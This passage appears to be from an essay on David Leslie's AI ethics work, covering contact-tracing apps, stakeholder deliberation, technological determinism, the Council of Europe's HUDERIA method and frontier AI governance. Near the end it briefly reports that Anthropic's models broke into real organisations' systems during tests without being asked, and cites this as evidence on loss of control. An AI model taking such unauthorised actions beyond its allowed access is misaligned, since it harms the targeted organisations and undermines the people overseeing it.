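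The automated design protects privacy best, but Leslie has serious doubts about it. Bluetooth signals pass through thin walls and shop screens, so the app may count people as contacts when they were never exposed. It may also miss a short meeting in an unventilated room. A human tracer can ask about such things and explain the result, whereas a person who gets an unexplained alert has no reasons to assess and nobody to question. Leslie fears that developers who pursue privacy alone could weaken autonomy and solidarity. He rejects the choice between state surveillance and full automation, and calls for apps that are proportionate, based on consent, open to public oversight and temporary.

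A health authority could use his procedures to work through this. The oldest is the Stakeholder Impact Assessment in the 2019 guide, a set of questions that the team answers before building the system, before launch, and at intervals afterwards. Leslie first asks who is affected and who is most vulnerable. He then asks whether the outcome that the system measures is defined in a fair and widely acceptable way. For the app, that outcome is a "close contact". A cashier who works behind a screen might receive repeated alerts and lose wages each time she isolates, while an older man without a smartphone would receive no warning.

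In 2020 Leslie added the CARE & Act framework, which he adapted from a UK research council's guidance. A team using it considers context, anticipates impacts, reflects on purposes, engages inclusively, and then acts on what it has learned. Context comes first because a team cannot foresee an app's effects without knowing where people will use it. During a pandemic, the context includes emergency powers that may outlast the emergency and frightened people who may struggle to consent freely. When reflecting on purposes, the team would ask whether it wants to help human tracers or replace them.

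The workbooks give more detail on stakeholder engagement, the organised involvement of people whom a system may affect. The team first lists these people and considers what makes some of them vulnerable. It then examines its own position, meaning how its members' backgrounds, training and employer shape what they notice. For example, cryptographers may see the state as the main threat, while epidemiologists who work for it may assume it acts in good faith. Finally, the team chooses one of four levels of participation based on the project's risks and the gaps in the team's own experience.

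| Level | What affected people can do | Possible use for a tracing app |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Read the impact assessment | The health authority publishes it online |
| Consult | Comment on topics the team has chosen | Residents answer a survey about privacy settings |
| Partner | Help set the topics and share decisions | Shop workers help to define a close contact |
| Empower | Carry out their own assessment and decide whether the system is justified | A citizens' jury decides whether the app should go ahead |

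Leslie and colleagues describe a citizens' jury as 12 to 24 people who represent the local population and deliberate for two to seven days. A tracing app would probably call for one of the two higher levels of engagement because it can affect people's health and freedom. Involving the public also has a practical purpose. Some researchers estimated that three-fifths of the population would have to use such an app for it to bring the epidemic under control, and people who distrust it can refuse to install it.

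Finally, the team revisits its assessment as the system and its surroundings change, and withdraws the system if necessary. Singapore's TraceTogether app shows why this is needed. In 2020 Leslie described it as more consent-based and privacy-aware than the other Asian systems. In January 2021 the government confirmed that police could obtain the app's data for criminal investigations, although ministers had earlier said that only contact tracers would use the data. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of serious crimes. People who had accepted the app on the original terms had good reason to reconsider.

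### Who decides after the consultation

The Alan Turing Institute lists conditions for meaningful deliberation, such as sincerity and freedom from coercion, that closely match Habermas's account of fair argument. Its condition on inclusion is narrower than his, however, because it protects only people who have a stake in the issue "and who could make a contribution" to understanding it. A person must therefore meet both a moral requirement, having a stake, and an epistemic one, being able to contribute. A tenant flagged by software who has nothing new to say about it would lose a protection that she has under discourse ethics.

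The procedure also leaves most of the power with the team. In the 2019 guide, the team opens its first assessment to the public only if it has concluded that the effects will be significant. Under the workbooks, the team chooses the level of participation and, at the "consult" level, also the topics. The assessment template has no question about which objections the team rejected, or why. Even in the workbook's example of a citizens' jury on public transport, the jurors draft a roadmap that becomes one part of a wider assessment.

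This process is circular because the team needs outsiders to point out risks it may not see, but decides how far to involve them by estimating those risks. The team is supposed to reduce this problem by examining its own position, but it carries out that examination itself. A council could avoid the problem by letting a claimants' organisation demand a higher level of participation.

In Habermas's political theory, parliaments and public bodies decide, while citizens argue in public and try to influence them, so he would not object merely because officials make the final decision. Leslie's own framework also gives a reason to leave the decision with the council. He wants an unbroken chain of people who answer for a system, and jurors who serve for a week cannot answer for harm it does a year later. But the same principle requires those in the chain to give sincere and sound reasons for what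 they do. A team that applied this requirement to the consultation would have to publish the main objections and explain why it had accepted or rejected each one. The tenant could then challenge a bad explanation, even though she had no vote.

### Unequal power and lasting disagreement

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young doubted that fair rules of argument would be enough. She observed that such rules tend to favour people who speak calmly, in general terms and in good order, which often depends on education. Others can attend the meeting and still not be taken seriously. She wanted storytelling and rhetoric to count as well. The workbook is open to this criticism because it illustrates meaningful dialogue with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include being brief and orderly. A claimant who gives a long and angry account of how officials disbelieved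 her would break both maxims, even though her account might be the most useful thing the council hears.

Fraser objected to the idea that people can set aside their differences in status when they deliberate. She argued that when unequal parties talk as if they were equals, the stronger usually benefit, because the inequality still affects who interrupts and who gives way. Disadvantaged groups therefore need places of their own to work out what they want to say. For the tenants, this might mean meeting without council staff and having money for their own technical adviser before any consultation begins.

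The Institute concedes much of this, including that real deliberation is often "steered by, and crafted to protect, the interests of the dominant". It recommends training and technical resources for people who have lacked them, and Leslie and colleagues also suggest paying participants and providing childcare. The Institute adds that the ideal conditions help a team notice when a discussion falls short of them. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the conditions as unrealistic. It is a weaker answer to Young and Fraser, because a facilitator employed by the council can help a tenant speak but cannot make the council act on what she says.

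In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed both informing and consulting people as tokenism when those people have no assurance that their views will change anything. Leslie and colleagues similarly warn against "cosmetic tools" that legitimise a project without real participation. They recommend that the team state its aim clearly and record it. If time or money runs short, the team should also record how it balanced its aim against those limits. These records make a token exercise easier to expose, but a team can keep them in full and still do little to involve people.

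In *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) argue that Western perspectives have dominated data justice, the field that studies how the collection and use of data affect social inequality. They want affected people everywhere to take part on equal terms ("participatory parity") as "rights-holders and standards-setters". People who set standards decide in advance what every project must respect, so they have a say over the agenda that no single consultation can give them. The review was partly an attempt at this kind of participation. Twelve partner organisations, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, assessed draft guidelines and answered a survey that shaped its six themes of power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. Leslie and colleagues still wrote the text, and they admit that work begun in a mainly Western academic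 setting may preserve the divisions they are trying to overcome.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that some political conflicts have no rational solution, so even equal power would not produce agreement, and any settlement favours one side. Officials who present the settlement as a consensus hide the fact that somebody lost. She wants democracies to treat opponents as legitimate adversaries who will go on disagreeing.

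One of the Institute's examples fits her view. An automated system for approving building sites would speed up the supply of housing, but it would also end the lengthy consultations through which residents and council staff come to trust one another. The Institute suggests that a team can either compare the consequences, which may favour the new homes, or treat social cohesion as a principle that no benefit outweighs. The two approaches can give opposite answers, and the Institute says only that the right one may depend on context. A family waiting for housing and a resident who values the consultations could still disagree even if they understood each other's reasons.

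Leslie often describes the aim of deliberation as consensus, which leaves him open to Mouffe's criticism of consensus. His procedures are closer to her view, because reassessments and expiry dates make each decision temporary. A team could also record the losing side's reasons next to its decision, so that the next reassessment starts with those reasons.

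## Technological determinism and democratic control of AI

Leslie's procedures for deliberation assume that people still have something to decide. If AI will develop the same way whatever anyone does, a citizens' jury can only help people prepare for it. Much of his work therefore depends on rejecting technological determinism, although he rarely argues against it at length.

### Determinism and neutrality

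Technological determinists hold that each invention leads to the next along a fixed path, whatever people want, and that social outcomes follow from the technology. Readers often consider Karl Marx a determinist because he wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. *Understanding AI and power* describes a similar outlook in national AI agendas, which present AI as a "predictable, linear, inevitable" source of social benefits.

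A different claim is that technology is neutral, meaning that a tool carries no values of its own and is good or bad only according to how people use it. Someone who thinks that mills create feudal lords cannot also believe this, but someone who thinks that technology follows a fixed path can. An AI executive might say that powerful systems are coming whoever builds them, and that what matters is how people use them. This would excuse the company both for building the system and for what its customers do with it.

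In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reject the "deterministic view of technology as operationally autonomous and inherently value-neutral", citing research against it. Leslie is the last of the paper's twelve authors.

In his 2021 essay, Leslie is more concerned with the neutrality of data scientists than with that of their tools. He takes the phrase "myth of neutrality" from Leonelli and criticises data scientists who see themselves as "mathematical guns-for-hire". One of his examples is also evidence against determinism. During the pandemic, US prison officials used a tool that predicts reoffending to decide which inmates could move to home confinement. The tool had a documented history of racial bias, so its use exposed Black inmates to a higher risk of infection. It carried this bias into its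 new use, so it was not neutral. But it did not determine the outcome, because officials could have chosen whom to release by age and health instead.

Leslie can still accept that technologies make some outcomes more likely than others. He has to, because otherwise it would hardly matter how people designed them.

### Von Neumann's crisis

Leslie opens his 2020 paper with "Can we survive technology?", a popular essay from June 1955 in which the mathematician John von Neumann described a "maturing crisis of technology". On Leslie's reading, inventions had begun to affect the whole world faster than people could develop the ethical and political understanding to manage them. The dangers ranged from nuclear war to deliberate changes to the climate. Leslie thinks this worry applies especially to AI, and asks whether society has the values and practices it needs to "responsibly steer and constrain"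 it.

Von Neumann does not fully support Leslie's position, because he was closer to determinism. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote in the same essay. He thought that useful and dangerous techniques were too entangled for anyone to ban only the dangerous ones, and that the only safety lay in good day-to-day judgement. Leslie agrees with his account of the problem but is more hopeful that people can steer technology.

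Later in the paper, Leslie warns that the emergency powers governments took during the pandemic could lead to a weakened rule of law, the abuse of unchecked authority and "surveillance creep", in which surveillance spreads beyond its original purpose. He calls these "political possibilities rather than societal inevitabilities". Singapore's contact-tracing app supports his view, since the police could use its data only because the government chose to let them.

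Leslie is writing there about political dangers in an emergency, so reading the remark as a general thesis about technology is an interpretation. His 2021 essay supports that reading, because it shows that he rejects optimistic determinism as well as the pessimistic kind. Its title adapts Martin Luther King's saying that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. Leslie denies that it is "inevitable or predetermined" that data science will serve the public good in the end, and warns that people who believe it is may become complacent.

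### From choice to shared control

Leslie's writings suggest an argument from the rejection of technological determinism to democratic control of AI, though he does not set it out. AI develops as it does because identifiable people and firms choose what to build, which data to use and when to release a system. They could choose differently, so AI's course can change. The people AI affects should therefore share control over it.

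Leslie is fairly specific about who makes the choices. In 2021 he wrote that large technology companies were making AI research less democratic through their private datasets, money and computing power. They control researchers' access to data and computing, employ academics who also keep university posts, and shape the terms of open research to protect their intellectual property. A government that wants to steer AI therefore has only a few companies to deal with, but they can resist. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* reports that the people who finance and direct AI development have been spending more on politics.

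The earlier steps do not imply that affected people should share control. Other people do not gain a right to make a decision just because it could have gone otherwise or because it affects them. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her decision matters a great deal to all four men, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it.

Leslie therefore needs a premise about democracy. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) lists three common justifications for democracy, which are that it makes the use of power legitimate, that it treats people as equals and protects them from domination, and that it draws on the knowledge of many people. Leslie's arguments for deliberation mostly concern legitimacy and knowledge, but domination better explains how AI differs from Nozick's case. The woman in that case decides about her own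 life and the men remain free to live theirs, whereas the tenant in the housing benefit example lives under the council's rules and cannot opt out of them without risking her home. The premise Leslie needs might be that people should share control over any power that they cannot reasonably escape and that shapes the basic terms of their lives.

With this premise, the argument supports democratic control of software that public bodies impose on people, and probably also of models on which whole economies come to depend. This is narrower than control by everyone affected, since it excludes a start-up's chess app, for example, even if many players dislike it.

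The premise also leaves open how much control people should have. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue for public contestability, meaning that people can collectively challenge decisions that do not serve the public interest. This could protect the tenant from arbitrary treatment even if she had no part in the original decision. But such challenges usually come late, and by the time people can object to a general-purpose model, its developer has decided what to build and spent the money.

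### Outcomes that nobody chose

The step from choice to change also has a weakness, because competition can lead people to an outcome they would all have preferred to avoid. For example, two AI firms might both want six more months to test their next models, while each fears losing customers if the other releases first. In the table, firm A's result comes first, and a higher number means a result the firm prefers more.

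| | Firm B tests | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by rushing whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests and 2 instead of 1 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both firms rush and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An engineer who says "if we don't, they will" is predicting what her rivals will do, and she may be right. She can make this prediction without being a technological determinist.

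Leslie knows that competition drives AI development. In 2020 he blamed the pace of innovation on "the hasty pursuit of competitive advantage", and in 2021 he criticised a geopolitical race to "a nonexistent technological finish line". But the dilemma exists even without a finish line, because a firm can still lose its customers and a state can still lose its military lead.

A better answer is that a government can change the incentives. If it fines any firm that skips the tests, and the fine is more than 1 on the table's scale, testing becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. This gives democratic control a clear purpose, because a legislature can bind all the firms in its territory at once, which no firm can do to its rivals. Route Fifty's *Who wins the AI race is the wrong question* (2026) reports that leading AI companies are pausing model work over cybersecurity concerns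 and asking government to help develop tools to pace AI. The pauses suggest that competition leaves some room for restraint, though the request for help suggests that the companies doubt they can manage it alone.

States have no legislature above them, but Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could push them to cooperate. In earlier cases, it argues, risks that experts had long understood became governable only after a visible failure overcame political resistance. If that is right, states can change course, but perhaps only at certain moments and if they have prepared for them.

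Democratic control might even make the race between states worse, because voters may want their own country to win. Brookings wants American leadership in AI to be accountable to democratic institutions, but assumes that the United States should lead. If people in rival countries also want their own country to lead, each public may vote for a race whose result none of them wants.

### The Council of Europe and HUDERIA

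Leslie's work for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, was part of an attempt to get states to act together. In 2020 the Council's first committee on AI concluded that existing law was inadequate and a new legal framework was needed. In *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), Leslie, Burr and colleagues explained the committee's study to a general audience. They wrote that society was at a "pivot-point" in deciding humanity's future, and that AI needed "democratically-led human intervention" to guide it in the right direction.

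Much of the primer's content comes from the committee's study, so it is weaker evidence of Leslie's own views than his essays are. The democratic intervention it describes is also fairly conventional, with governments negotiating a legal framework and consulting the public. In the foreword, Lord Clement-Jones says he hopes the primer will prevent a "specialist few" from making the decisions alone.

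In *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI systems*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) then proposed procedures to help project teams comply with a binding framework. For example, a council that wanted to use AI to score housing benefit claims would begin by answering questions about the system and its setting. A digital form would turn the answers into a report giving a provisional risk level and advice on which rights to examine and how far to involve the public.

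The council and the people it involved would then assess how the software might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They would judge how serious each effect was, plan how to reduce it, and arrange remedies for anyone harmed. Finally, the council would write an "assurance case", a structured argument that supports each claim about the system with evidence. If the council claimed that the software treated disabled claimants fairly, for example, it might have to produce test results.

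Leslie and his colleagues called the third part of this process HUDERIA, short for Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment. The name later covered the whole method. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened its treaty on AI for signature, and in November its Committee on AI, which Leslie advised, adopted the HUDERIA methodology. The committee kept the risk analysis, stakeholder engagement and impact assessment. It made the mitigation plan a separate part and stopped treating the assurance case as one. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but the methodology is only guidance, so those states can assess risks in other ways.

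Even if a state required HUDERIA, people would have only limited control over how AI develops, because the process starts only once a team has a project in mind. Claimants could help change the council's software, and might persuade the council to abandon it, but they would have no say over the general-purpose model that a supplier had built it on.

### Who decides about frontier AI

Leslie took up this larger question in the *Harvard Data Science Review* after generative AI spread rapidly. *Future Shock* (Leslie and Meng, 2024) introduced a collection of articles on the subject. The title comes from the writer Alvin Toffler, who used the phrase for the disorientation people feel when too much changes too quickly.

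Leslie and Perini (2024) argue in *Future Shock*, an article in the same collection, that AI policy was in crisis because public concern grew while effective regulation did not. They blame governments for failing to enforce copyright and data protection law, and for leaving regulators without the capacity to deal with AI. They also criticise undemocratic standard-setting and companies that used ethics for show. Most of these are things people did or failed to do, which fits Leslie's rejection of determinism.

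Leslie and Perini also describe how a few large companies came to control the data, computing power and skills behind generative AI. They treat this concentration as both a cause and a by-product of the technology's growth. It can reinforce itself because larger models cost more, so fewer firms can afford them, and those firms can use the income to build still larger ones. Firms may choose every step without anyone having planned the result.

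In *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*, Leslie and sixteen co-authors, including Ashurst and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, ask who controls "frontier AI", the policymakers' term for the most capable general-purpose models. At the UK's AI Safety Summit and in the G7's Hiroshima process, both in 2023, governments said that humanity had reached a turning point. They then agreed on voluntary commitments and non-binding codes, and set up safety institutes with few powers. Leslie and his co-authors consider these measures far too limited for the problem. They focus instead on who sets the agenda, who decides when and where companies deploy the models, and who benefits.

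Leslie can hardly object to talk of a turning point in itself, since he and his co-authors wrote of a "pivot-point" in 2021. His stronger objection is that governments announced a historic choice but left it to the same companies.

Leslie and colleagues propose treating AI as a global public utility under democratic control, with communities helping to set its agenda. This would be harder than regulating a water company, which usually has a local monopoly and supplies much the same product every year, so a regulator can cap its prices and require it to serve everyone. AI developers compete across borders, and their products change every few months. One country could regulate its own developers as utilities, but their foreign rivals would carry on as before. A global utility would avoid this problem but would need a global authority, which competing states have not been willing to create.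 Public ownership would not guarantee democratic control either, because a ministry can make decisions in private just as a company can.

*Towards a sociotechnical ecology of artificial intelligence* (2025), an article by Domínguez Hernández, Perini and colleagues with Leslie as last author, also deals with power. It covers accountability and governance in a global context. Opponents of determinism often use "sociotechnical" for the view that people, institutions and machines shape one another.

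### Catastrophic risk and expert action

In May 2023 many prominent figures in AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reply that the research behind such claims was "scant and broadly disputed", and that the claims drew policymakers' attention away from harms that AI was already causing. They add that these harms fall disproportionately on marginalised communities, which have little say in decisions about AI.

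Some of this dispute is about which harms deserve attention first. Determinism becomes relevant when people describe superintelligent AI as something that will arrive regardless, because this hides the decisions of the companies trying to build it. But many people who fear extinction are not determinists. In March 2023, several researchers who would later sign the extinction statement signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought AI development could not be stopped.

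Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticizes "AI 2027", a widely read forecast of a race to superintelligence, for saying too little about who should make decisions about AI. On this reading, the forecast treats the public as people whom elites must protect from a catastrophe.

Leslie takes catastrophic risks seriously. In 2020 he warned that conflicts over AI could endanger "the future of life itself", through cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological warfare, nuclear terrorism and autonomous weapons. He blamed human rivalry, and did not discuss machines that pursue goals of their own. Four years later he and his co-authors called the catastrophic risks under discussion "largely speculative". Loss of control is now less speculative, since Anthropic's models have broken into real organisations' systems during tests. These break-ins came nowhere near causing extinction,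 but nobody had asked the models to attack real targets.

People who worry most about catastrophe can answer that shared control is too slow. If a developer publishes a dangerous model, others may copy it, and nobody can then recall it. The evidence may also be unsafe to discuss in public, because people could learn how to design a pathogen from a hearing on how a model helps to do it. A small group of experts with the power to block a release could act in days and keep the details secret. Case studies by Chatham House offer some support for this, as they suggest that governance in a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring.

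But this is an argument for delegating power to experts, which democracies often do. A legislature can decide in advance which dangers justify blocking a model, who may block it, for how long, and who reviews the decision. Leslie wanted similar limits on contact-tracing apps, which governments also needed quickly. Experts are the right people to estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but their knowledge gives them no special authority to decide how much of that risk is worth accepting in return for better medicines. The conflict is sharpest when a danger is so new that no legislature has considered it, because the experts must then make that value judgement themselves.

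### US government access before release

Events in the United States in 2026 test both views. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

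These events are evidence against determinism, since a government took two leading models off the market for almost three weeks. They also show that a state can act despite competition, although an order against one company may lead its customers to switch to competitors. A rule that applied to every company would avoid this.

Supporters of fast expert action got the speed they wanted, but it is less clear that experts made the decisions. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without that information, the public cannot easily judge whether specialists had found a serious danger or officials had other reasons. The case for trusting experts depends on their judgement being good, and outsiders need some record of their decisions to assess that, even though some of the evidence may well need to stay secret.

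The policy does worse by Leslie's standards. It has some democratic authority, because an elected president is responsible for it. But people can hardly help set criteria they cannot see, or challenge a licensing requirement that officially does not exist. The policy therefore falls short even of the contestability that Cohen and Suzor defend. Congress could fix much of this without giving up speed if it defined the grounds for blocking a release, limited how long each block could last, and required officials to publish their reasons afterwards with the dangerous details removed.

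Such a law would still give the public little influence over what companies build. Officials would examine a model in the month before its release, after the company had made most of the important decisions. As Route Fifty points out, slowing AI down does not settle who benefits from it or who is harmed by it. A model could pass every test for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a council could still use it to stop a tenant's housing benefit before anyone had read her file.
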